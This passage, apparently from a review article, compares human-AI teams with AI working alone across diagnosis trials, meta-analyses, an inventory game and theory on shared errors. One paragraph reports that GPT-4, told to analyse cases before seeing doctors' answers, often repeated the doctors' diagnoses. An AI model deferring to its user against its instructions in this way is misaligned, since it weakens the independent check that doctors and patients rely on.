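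The researchers' prompts also affected these scores. In early tests, the models often didn't follow the multiple-choice format when asked both questions at once, so the researchers asked each question separately. The models alone would presumably have scored lower with a single combined prompt, even with the same medical knowledge. The researchers added the tests of the models alone after registering their study plan.

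Testing a team costs less when a language model plays the patient. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, and its final answers named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The simulated patients were much more successful than real people, and they did well on different scenarios. Exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did with a model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on licensing questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

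### Trials with new workflows, trained doctors and a newer model

GPT-4 and the three models in the British study are now old, and their exact scores say little about current systems. Later trials changed how doctors and the model work together, tested doctors who had training, or used a newer model. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's advantage over unaided doctors reached the team. With H for the human alone, it is

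share = (T − H) / (A − H)

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Qazi and colleagues, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

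In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same six cases and marking scheme as Goh and colleagues. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on any disagreements. After watching a demonstration, the 70 doctors pasted in the whole case, so GPT-4's input no longer depended on what they thought to mention. One group saw GPT-4's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could then revise.

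The gap between the AI alone and the team shrank to 2 points when GPT-4 went first and 5 points when the doctor did. These gaps use the AI's average score of 87%, because the 90% in the paper's abstract is a median and the other scores are averages. The AI-alone score is also more comparable to the team's than in the earlier trial. It comes from 30 of the first answers that doctors in this trial received, so the model had the same prompt in both conditions.

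Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since the earlier trial to tailoring GPT-4 for collaboration. Their trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of other changes. About 39% of their doctors already used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. This greater experience might have helped them gain more from the tailored system, and it might have improved their results even with ordinary ChatGPT.

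The scoring also slightly favoured the team. GPT-4 suggested seven next steps in no particular order, and the graders counted only the first three, whereas the doctors could pick the best three. Asking the model to rank its suggestions might have raised the AI-alone score.

When the doctor answered first, the model did not behave quite as it had when the researchers scored it alone. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. When the model repeats the doctor's diagnoses, the doctor has less chance to find a mistake.

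In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan who had learned to use language models. LUMS, the lead researcher's university, reports that the 58 doctors had 20 hours of training, including how to recognise the AI's errors. After adjustment, doctors with GPT-4o scored 27.5 points higher than those with conventional resources. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

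The abstract concludes that doctors need education in AI, but the trial didn't test the value of that training, because both groups received it. It measured how much GPT-4o helped trained doctors. The large gain may also be partly due to the low starting score, which left far more room for improvement than in the American trials. Doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the AI missed. Some of those wins must be due to chance, but if many are real, a team that could recognise such cases would do better than the AI alone.

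GPT-5 was the newest model in these trials. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, who each diagnosed up to ten difficult cases. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the AI group answered, read a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then change their answer. The control group had no reference material, so it was a weaker baseline than the control groups in the American trials.

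Doctors with GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than the control group and 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone. The doctors asked GPT-5 no questions, so poor questions can't explain why they did worse than the model alone. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them. Adding the suggestion to a list of three would usually have required them to give up little, since they could have kept their own two best guesses.

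The published counts imply an even larger missed opportunity. The doctors' first answers were right 69 times, or about 25% of the time, so there were about 272 answers. GPT-5 could have corrected another 178, so the doctor, GPT-5 or both had the right diagnosis for 247 answers, or about 91%. GPT-5 was therefore right on 88% of the answers that the doctors first got wrong. For its overall accuracy to be 77.1%, it must have been right on fewer than half of those they got right. That could happen in a study with only ten cases. But the 77.1% may come from separate runs of the model, and the suggestions that the doctors saw may have been more accurate.

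The doctors' first answers are not a good measure of unaided performance in this trial. They were right 25% of the time, compared with 37% in the control group, perhaps because people try less hard when they know that help is coming. Everett and colleagues also used first answers as their human-alone baseline, but the problem was probably small in their trial, since the result of 75% was close to the 74% in the earlier trial.

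The gap between the team and the AI alone therefore narrowed sharply on the original six cases, but it has not narrowed steadily as models have improved. It was 16 points with GPT-4 in 2023 and about 20 with GPT-5, though these figures are not directly comparable because the marking scheme in the American trials gave partial credit and the French one did not. Still, the French result shows that a better model and a complete description of the case are not enough to close the gap if doctors don't adopt the model's answer.

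### Choosing the input for the comparison

An AI-alone score measures a model on inputs the experimenter chose, including the prompt, the prepared case and the required form of answer. A team score also depends on the interface, what the user asks and how much the user trusts the reply. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a study of radiology cases, attributes differences between groups of doctors to the format of GPT-4's explanations. A gap between the two scores can therefore come from a badly designed interface as well as from a doctor's poor judgment.

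The right test input depends on how the model will be used. A clinic that wants to know whether patients could use a chatbot without a doctor needs to test it on what patients type, including the details they leave out. On that test, the models in the British study mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time instead of 95%. A hospital that would feed its records to a model automatically should test the model on those records. If it plans to have doctors consult the model, it also needs to measure how often the model gives them a right answer and how often they then adopt it. Better questions, or a model that asks its own, would help if right answers seldom appear. If doctors see right answers but seldom adopt them, the hospital should change how the model presents its answers.

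## What pooled experiments show about teams and the AI alone

The trials with doctors in the previous section used different cases and interfaces, and the team trailed the AI alone by 2 to about 20 points. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have done two meta-analyses of human-AI teams, one in 2024 and one in October 2026, pooling many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for patterns.

Both express results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations and slightly corrected for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

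### Fake hotel reviews and birds

The 2024 review illustrates its results with an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), in which crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The workers were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with an AI's help, while the AI alone was 73% accurate. Augmentation was therefore 14 points and synergy was −4 points. If participants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, those differences would be *g* values of about 1.4 and −0.4.

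The AI in this experiment was a mock-up. Cabrera and colleagues fixed its answers so that it was right on 22 of every 30 reviews, and told participants it was 90% accurate. A real classifier had scored 87% on the same task in the 2019 study described earlier, so the size of the team's deficit partly depends on the accuracy the researchers chose. With about 25 people in each group, a gap of 4 points could also be due to chance.

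The same researchers used the same design for bird photographs, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone were 81% accurate and the team was 90% accurate, a synergy of 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it.

### Two reviews with similar averages

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) included only experiments that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Most of the AI was traditional, such as image classifiers, and 65 of the 370 effects came from mock-ups of AI. The 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. Brackets give 95% intervals.

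| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effects with a result for the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Augmentation (*g*) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (*g*) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both reviews, the average team did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners. The intervals for synergy overlap too much to show that generative AI has reduced it. But the results with generative AI don't continue the apparent improvement in the older experiments, where average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023.

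The augmentation figures may be too high. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither review found a clear pattern like this for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues think the difference may arise because researchers and journals mostly care whether the team beats the human.

### Worse than the better partner, but not always worse than the AI

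The 2024 review mainly compared human-AI teams with whichever partner scored higher alone. In about a third of the effects (121 of 370) that was the human, so this comparison does not show that AI alone beats human-AI teams. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the review, nevertheless says that teams did not do better than "the baseline of AI on its own".

The supplement to the preprint of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) also compares teams with the AI alone in every experiment. On average, the teams did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat the AI alone in 165 of 315 comparisons and beat both the AI alone and the human alone in 140.

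The average of 0.30 combines two very different groups of experiments. Teams did worse than the AI by 0.53 where the AI was better than the human and, unsurprisingly, beat it by 2.20 where the human was better. Synergy followed the same pattern, at −0.54 where the AI was better and 0.46 where the human was.

The 2024 results therefore support the narrower conclusion that an organisation should expect a human-AI team to do worse than the AI alone if it already knows that the AI is better than its staff at the task. This applies at least to the kinds of teamwork that researchers tested. In more than 95% of the systems in that review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

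### A review run by AI agents

The 2026 review, AutoAnalysis, updates itself as new studies appear. Vaccaro and colleagues registered its rules in advance, and AI agents then did most of the work.

The process began with a database search in June 2026 and the studies listed in twelve earlier reviews. Whenever a paper qualified, an agent looked up every work that cited it and every work it cited. By late October these searches had produced 15,495 records. An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, based on GPT-6 Astra, read the full papers, accepted 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants.

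The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, check separate random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

The agreement figures are less impressive than they seem, because most papers are rejected at each stage. If the samples were typical, an auditor that rejected every paper without reading it would have agreed with about 84% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. According to the paper, the disagreements at the second stage were cases in which the auditor couldn't get the full text, so they may not be mistakes by the reviewing agent. But a sample with only about five accepted papers can't show how often the agents miss studies they should include.

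The check on the numbers is more informative. It found no errors in 30 papers, but up to about 10% of all papers could still contain errors. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their checks as a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study, and they call for larger independent audits. They also warn that models from different families can make similar mistakes.

The review is also limited to peer-reviewed work in English, and it combines measures as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality. Effects varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

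### The experiments that left out the AI alone

The 171 effects with a result for the AI alone came from only 54 of the 451 experiments. The synergy figure of −0.35 is therefore based on a small part of the collection, unlike the augmentation figure of 0.53, which is based on all of it. The average synergy of the other 1,784 effects is unknown because they have no result for the AI alone. If it were just 0.03 and each effect counted equally, the average synergy for the whole collection would be zero.

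The 54 experiments probably differ from the rest. An AI alone is easiest to test when the task has an answer key, as a diagnosis or an exam question does. In the 2026 review, the AI's advantage over people was larger on such decision tasks than on tasks that involve creating something. If decision tasks are more common among the 54 than among the rest, synergy across all the experiments could be less negative than −0.35.

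In other experiments, the AI alone would make no sense as a condition. Four of the twelve earlier reviews that supplied studies were about education, where researchers often want to know how much students learn with a chatbot's help. Having the chatbot do the exercise alone would not measure student learning, so leaving out that condition is not a flaw in such a study.

Researchers' expectations could bias the result in either direction. Some may test the AI alone because they suspect it will beat the team, which would make the 54 experiments look worse than the rest. Others may test it and leave out an embarrassing result, which would make the 54 look better. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that studies of generative AI tended not to test the AI alone, and that it might do the task better and faster than the crowd workers in those studies.

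A few unusual experiments also noticeably influenced the pooled result. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the 8 of the 54 that differed most from the others, synergy moved from −0.35 to −0.20, still clearly below zero. Comparing augmentation in the 54 experiments with augmentation in the other 397 would show whether the 54 are unusual in that respect, but it wouldn't supply the missing results. To get those, researchers would have to run the AI on the original tasks, which may take little work where the materials and the model are still available.

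### Division of labour

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task. In some, they divided it, for example by taking different subtasks. In the 2026 review, experiments with a division of labour had higher augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031).

The 2024 review had only four effects of this kind, from three experiments. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could not settle the matter. The supplement to *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* describes all three:

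| Division of labour | Human alone | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists correct an AI's analysis, and the AI then assesses the patient (Lee and colleagues, 2021) | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| An AI classifies some images and passes on those a person is likelier to get right (Hemmer and colleagues, 2023) | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| An AI drafts a summary and a person edits it (Lai and colleagues, 2022) | 5.8 of 7 | 4.7 of 7 | 5.5 of 7 |

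In the first two experiments, the people and the AI each contributed something the other lacked or did worse. In the third, people wrote better summaries from scratch than by editing the AI's draft, so dividing the work does not guarantee synergy. The division of work in the second experiment resembles that in the fact-checking study described earlier.

### Explanations

The two reviews seem to disagree about whether explanations are associated with higher augmentation. In the 2024 review, augmentation was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without them, and synergy was −0.25 with them and −0.21 without. Neither difference was significant. In the 2026 review, augmentation was higher in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but the paper reports no such association with synergy.

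Both findings could be true, because explanations that only make people defer to a better AI produce augmentation without synergy. Also, the older explanations were often heatmaps or lists of factors, while a chatbot's explanation can include facts and arguments that the user didn't have.

But the explanations may have had no effect. The analysis compares experiments that included explanations with experiments that didn't, and the two sets may differ in many other ways. For example, those with explanations may have used stronger models. In the same review, augmentation was higher when the AI alone was better than the human alone, so stronger models could produce the association by themselves.

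The association between division of labour and synergy has the same weakness, because researchers may divide the work mainly on tasks where they already know that people and AI have different strengths. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Ten independent tests on pure noise have about a 27% chance of giving at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower. Vaccaro and colleagues present all these associations as ideas for future experiments.

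Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked again at the 2024 data and suggest that explanations help when people can learn from them. They recorded whether participants found out the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations, synergy averaged 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with this feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it.

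The idea is reasonable, because someone who never learns the right answer has little chance to discover which explanations accompany mistakes. But only 24 effects had both explanations and feedback, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment. (Berger and colleagues also count 172 effects with explanations, while the original review counted 142.) In the study by Bansal and colleagues, which is in the pooled data, teams got feedback and outperformed both the human and the AI working alone, but they did so about equally well without explanations. Experiments like this one could associate explanations and feedback with synergy even if the explanations contributed nothing. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

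### The luck in the better score

Both reviews compare the team with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in the same experiment. The higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck, so this comparison is slightly biased against the team.

Suppose the human and the AI have the same true accuracy μ. Their observed scores, *H* and *A*, each include an independent, normally distributed error with standard error *s*. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

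max(*H*, *A*) = (*H* + *A*)/2 + |*H* − *A*|/2

The first term is μ on average. The difference *H* − *A* has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*√2. The average size of such a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is its standard deviation times √(2/π), which here gives 2*s*/√π. Half of that is *s*/√π, so

average of max(*H*, *A*) = μ + *s*/√π ≈ μ + 0.56*s*

If *s* is 3 percentage points, the better score exceeds the true accuracy by about 1.7 points on average. A team that was exactly as accurate as both its members would then appear to have a synergy of −1.7 points.

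The two errors can differ in size. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection bias in randomised experiments, derives the general formula √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2π), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard errors. If the AI gives fixed answers to the same items that people judge, its score on those items has no error, and the bias in the example falls to 1.2 points. Errors that affect both scores equally, such as those from an unusually hard set of items, don't add to the bias because they don't change which score is higher.

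The bias also shrinks quickly when one partner is truly better, because chance then rarely changes which one scores higher. When *s* is 3 points for both partners, the bias is about 0.25 points if the true gap is 5 points and about 0.01 points if the gap is 10. The bias matters most in small experiments with evenly matched partners, which are also where synergy is most likely. Researchers can avoid it by using separate data to decide which partner is better, as Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose between probes.

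The bias is too small to explain the averages in the two reviews. In units of *g*, the standard error of a group's average is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the group. If the AI's score is no noisier than the human's, the bias is at most 0.56/√*n*, or about 0.11 with 25 people. The bias alone could produce an average synergy of −0.23 only if the human and the AI were equally good in every experiment and each group had about six people. An average of −0.35 would require groups of about three. In many experiments, one partner was much better than the other, which makes the bias even smaller.

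### Teams that ordered stock better than people or AI

Human-AI teams can succeed in individual experiments even when the average result is negative, and *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear success. In a classroom game based on real H&M clothing sales, 69 participants repeatedly decided how many units of a product to order. Ordering too few lost sales, and ordering too many led to storage costs. The score was profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over.

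| Who placed the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| The language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues calculate synergy using a score of 0.484 for the better single partner, slightly above the 0.482 in the table. The team that saw both recommendations scored 0.534, about 10% more, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The better partner's score may be partly due to luck, and correcting for that would, if anything, make the gain larger. Given the uncertainty in these scores, the general formula puts this bias at about 0.005 at most, a tenth of the gain.

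People seem to have helped by noticing things that the model missed. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The model sometimes failed to correct for this and followed the formula, while people ordered more. People also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and to the seasons. A stronger model might detect the missing orders without help, leaving people less to add.

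The details of the experiment limit how far the result extends. The "human alone" was a person with a formula, but the model had the same formula, so the comparison is still fair. The participants were all classroom volunteers, and they played with only three products. The other kind of team, in which the model placed the orders and a person gave occasional advice, did slightly worse than the model without advice. A researcher who tried both designs and reported only the better one would bias the results in the team's favour, the opposite of the bias described above. Baek and colleagues report both designs, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

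They also compared people who used the model with a harder standard, the higher of the model's score and each unaided person's score. The average gain was 0.048 for one product, −0.012 for another and 0.022 for the third, and only the first was clearly different from zero. Luck affects this standard too, since an unaided person who happened to do well in one game counts as a better partner than they are.

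Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than they or the model would have done alone. No participant played the same product both with and without the model, so the estimates come from comparing two groups. For every possible score, the researchers compared the share of each group at or below it, and the largest gap gives the minimum share of people who benefited. But the largest of many gaps tends to be partly due to chance. With about 21 people in each group, chance alone could produce a largest gap of up to 17 percentage points on average, so the lower estimates may overstate how many people must have benefited.

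## Whether the AI alone is the right standard for a team

In the pooled experiments where the AI alone did better than the person alone, teams did worse on average than the AI. This is a failure only if the AI could have worked alone and the experiments measured what the person was there to do.

### The case for removing the person

Bansal and colleagues base the standard on decision theory, arguing that "a rational developer would only deploy a team if it adds utility". At the imaginary bank, staff who see the model's answer, score and explanation make ten more mistakes per 1,000 applications than the model alone, so a rational bank would remove both the staff and the explanation. Having a person sign the refusal letter does not help an applicant who was wrongly refused.

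Keeping a person on the team can also give false comfort. Bansal and colleagues worry that explanations may simply soothe doctors into agreeing with the AI. The hospital would then seem to have a check on the AI without having one.

### Law, accountability and values

Bansal and colleagues give legal and ethical limits on automation as a reason for building human-AI teams, although they don't cite a particular law. If a rule requires humans to make a bank's decisions, the bank should compare the arrangements it is allowed to use, so the relevant figure is the 1-point gain from adding the explanation to the score. Lawmakers can still use the AI-alone figure to see how the rule affects accuracy, which here is one extra wrong decision per 100 applications.

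Such a rule doesn't guarantee real oversight, because a clerk who approves every recommendation formally complies but is exactly as accurate as the AI alone. To test oversight, experimenters could plant known errors among ordinary cases, then compare how many errors the staff catch and how many correct answers they overturn under each arrangement.

Responsibility for mistakes may also affect whether people use the AI. A reader's comment on Jessica Hullman's post about explainable AI describes a radiologist who will have to answer for mistakes and so may avoid a black box, even an accurate one. Suppose 40% of radiologists would use a tool without explanations that raises their accuracy by 10 points, while 80% would use a version with explanations that raises it by only 8. Across all radiologists, the average gain is 4 points without explanations and 6.4 with them. To test this, researchers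 would offer each version to a random group, let people decline it, and measure the accuracy of everyone's diagnoses, including those of people who declined.

Another reader imagines a loan officer who overrules the AI after learning that it rejected an applicant because the applicant, as a trans person, had less job security. If the applicant later defaults, an ordinary accuracy score counts the officer's decision as an error. Hullman agrees that explanations can be valuable when the formal statement of a decision leaves something out. The remedy is to add the missing value to the scoring rule before the experiment and score the AI alone by the same rule. A model with no information about whether applicants are trans might then do as well as the officer.

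### Rare and costly errors

The fraud studies showed that average accuracy ignores how serious each error is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and missing one case is as bad as doing 50 needless biopsies.

| | Missed cases | Needless biopsies | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, usual threshold | 5 | 20 | 97.5% | 270 |
| Team | 2 | 40 | 95.8% | 140 |
| AI alone, lower threshold | 2 | 30 | 96.8% | 130 |

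The team is less accurate than the AI is at its usual threshold, but it does about half as much harm. So the objection is right about accuracy, but it doesn't justify dropping the AI-alone condition, because in this example an AI that recommends biopsies more readily does slightly better than the team.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a way to choose the threshold. In its example, a biopsy is worth 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if it doesn't, and doing no biopsy is worth a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is *p*, a biopsy is worth *p* on average, so the doctor should do one whenever *p* is greater than ε. If ε is 0.1, an AI that recommends biopsies only above 50% is a weak baseline, because its threshold would be right only if ε were 0.5.

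Testing this benefit takes far more patients than testing average accuracy. With 20 sick patients, the difference between five missed cases and two could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop in missed cases from 25% to 10%, a study would need about 100 sick patients in each group, which at this rate of disease means 5,000 patients per group. Researchers can reduce the total by including a higher proportion of sick patients and weighting the results to match the real rate.

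### Failures outside the test set

A person may also be there to notice unforeseen problems, such as a new scanner that produces darker images. An ordinary test set contains no such cases, so a team's poor result on it is little reason to doubt this benefit, but the test also provides no evidence that the benefit exists.

There is some reason to expect people to catch a model's unusual errors. In the inventory game, they noticed missing orders that the model sometimes overlooked. But people who correct few of a model's ordinary errors may also miss unusual ones, especially if the model has usually been right for months.

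The bank's staff and the AI together make ten fewer correct decisions per thousand applications than the AI alone. Suppose a software fault would cause 500 wrong decisions before anyone else noticed, and the staff would prevent 400 of them. Keeping the staff then reduces total errors only if such faults occur more than once in every 40,000 applications.

A fair test would introduce faults without warning, such as incomes recorded in the wrong currency, and mix the affected applications with normal ones so that false alarms count too. The strong baseline would be the AI with an automatic alarm for unusual inputs. Another option is to have a person review a small random sample of decisions, which might catch a widespread fault with much less work than having a person decide every case.

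### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

The developer has to choose a system, but a patient has to decide whether to believe a diagnosis that a doctor and an AI have already made together. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues that synergy is more useful as evidence for the patient than as a target for the developer.

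Ferrario and colleagues rely on a theory called computational reliabilism, which holds that someone is justified in accepting a computed result if the process behind it is reliable, meaning it usually gives adequate results in cases of that kind. They treat the doctor, the AI and the rules for how they work together as one process. If this process has often beaten both the doctor alone and the AI alone, the two have probably been correcting each other's mistakes, which is a reason to trust the next diagnosis. Synergy can't be measured for that diagnosis, because measuring it requires knowing the correct diagnosis.

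Ferrario and colleagues call synergy "evidential rather than constitutive" of reliability, since a process can have either one without the other. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. On a hard task with many options, a person who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time might achieve synergy by reaching 40% together, but nobody should rely on the result. A patient therefore also needs other evidence, such as tests at other hospitals, results for different groups of patients, and checks after each software update.

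The cost of cooperation matters as well. One of the paper's invented cases is a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings with the help of an AI tool. The two usually agree, and each further round of checking takes scarce time and needs documentation that will stand up in court. The paper proposes the measure

net gain = (error of the better partner − error of the team) − λ × cost

where λ is the smallest improvement the institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose a laboratory wants at least one error avoided per ten hours of expert time, and teamwork adds 15 minutes per case. Over 1,000 cases that is 250 hours, so the team must avoid at least 25 errors. A synergy of one percentage point avoids only ten.

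Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require synergy, because such a rule could reward a worse system. A hospital where the AI alone is 90% accurate and the team is 89% accurate would fail, while a hospital where the AI alone is 75% accurate, the doctors alone are 78% accurate and the team is 82% accurate would pass.

This account explains what a record of synergy is good for, but the comparison with AI alone is still needed. A doctor who always defers to a perfect AI is part of a reliable process, but the AI without the doctor is just as reliable and costs less. A hospital choosing between the two still has to compare them.

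### How shared errors limit a team

If the person and the AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, neither can do much to correct the other. Let *e*ₕ and *e*ₐ be the error rates of the human and the AI, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the standard formula

P(both wrong) = *e*ₕ*e*ₐ + ρ√(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ)*e*ₐ(1 − *e*ₐ))

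The table applies it to a yes-or-no task in which both partners are 75% accurate and the team always chooses one of their two answers.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Best possible team | Team that picks correctly in 60% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 37.5% | 93.75% | 78.75% |
| 0.4 | 13.75% | 22.5% | 86.25% | 77.25% |
| 0.8 | 21.25% | 7.5% | 78.75% | 75.75% |

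A modest ability to tell who is right raises accuracy by 3.75 points when the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated, but by only 0.75 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues fit this pattern. The AI's errors overlapped with people's errors more on book reviews than on the other tasks, and its advice helped less there.

Guo, Wu and Yiu claim that above a critical correlation, no way of combining the partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner, but their formulas don't support this. For two partners with unrelated errors who are each 75% accurate, the formula for the best team gives an accuracy of 95.7%, although at least one of them is right only 93.75% of the time. In the paper's model, where each partner receives a normally distributed signal, the best combination of these two partners is about 83% accurate. Two equally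 accurate partners in that model gain accuracy by combining their signals unless the signals are identical.

A sounder bound applies when people don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be certain of making better forecasts by giving the AI's forecasts some weight. They assume that both forecasts follow the truth with normally distributed errors, and that the score is the average squared error. The person knows how their own forecasts relate to the truth and to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's follow the truth. In an equivalent form, their condition is

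γ < δ(1 − *R*²)

Here δ is the lowest value the person considers possible for the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the two forecasters' errors. *R* is the correlation between the person's own forecasts and the truth. The better the person forecasts, the less error the two can share before the guarantee no longer holds.

For example, suppose the truth and the AI's forecasts each have a variance of 1, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25. For a person with *R* = 0.6, the limit is 0.32, so the AI is certain to help. For a person with *R* = 0.8, the limit is 0.18, so the AI is not guaranteed to help. Even for the first person, the largest guaranteed improvement is only (0.32 − 0.25)², or about 0.005, compared with an average squared error of 0.64 without the AI.

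If the person knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to the truth, any new information in them would help. The condition arises because the person doesn't know this. It also concerns only improvement over the human alone, so a team that meets it could still perform worse than the AI alone.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of GPT-5 and human forecasters had a correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social-science experiments. The first figure probably overstates how similarly they reason, because two forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance make the same error whatever happens, even if they reached that forecast differently. Asking GPT-5 to argue against the obvious view made the correlation negative for the experiments. Combining its forecasts with the human ones then cut the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human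 forecasts alone.

Confidence scores alone don't solve the problem, even when they match each partner's accuracy perfectly. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves this for yes-or-no tasks. Any strategy guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the worse partner must nearly always follow the same partner, unless the other is completely certain. To do better safely, a team needs data on how the partners' judgments relate, so it has to test both on the same cases.

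### What an ideal user could do

The AI-alone score is what a team would get by always following the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose comparing teams with an ideal user, the ideal reasoner from the first section, who makes the best possible use of the available information. An ideal user who sees the AI's answer can always copy it, so this benchmark is never below the AI-alone score. If the two are equal, no training or redesign can produce synergy with that information. If the benchmark is higher, a team could in principle do better than the AI alone.

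The benchmark can also distinguish a useless explanation from a useful one that people ignore. Suppose a clinic examines 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, and its doctors correctly diagnose 70% of each group. Two systems draw boxes on some of the scans. The first marks the scans of 25 sick and 25 healthy patients. The second marks those of 40 sick and 10 healthy patients, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctors'.

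| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without boxes | 70% | 70% |
| Ideal user who knows the doctors' decisions and sees the boxes | 70% | 80% |
| Doctors with boxes | 70% | 70% |

An ordinary experiment would find no effect in either case. But the first system's boxes contain nothing useful, so the clinic should drop that system. The second system's boxes contain information that the doctors didn't use, so training or a clearer display might help. Even then, a program that labeled every patient with a box as sick would also be 80% accurate, so with these boxes alone the doctors could match the program but not beat it.

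Guo, Ustun and Hullman found both kinds of failure in real data. For the beer and book reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, the highlights added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained, so even an ideal user would have gained little. The other failure appeared in an audit of two small language models, where the task was to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Three sparse autoencoder features contained nearly all the information an ideal user needed, but they raised the actual user's accuracy by only two percentage points. The actual user was a language model standing in for a person, so the result may not hold for human auditors.

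In an earlier deepfake study, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available about the videos, and unaided people's decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, so they failed to use more than half of the information in the predictions.

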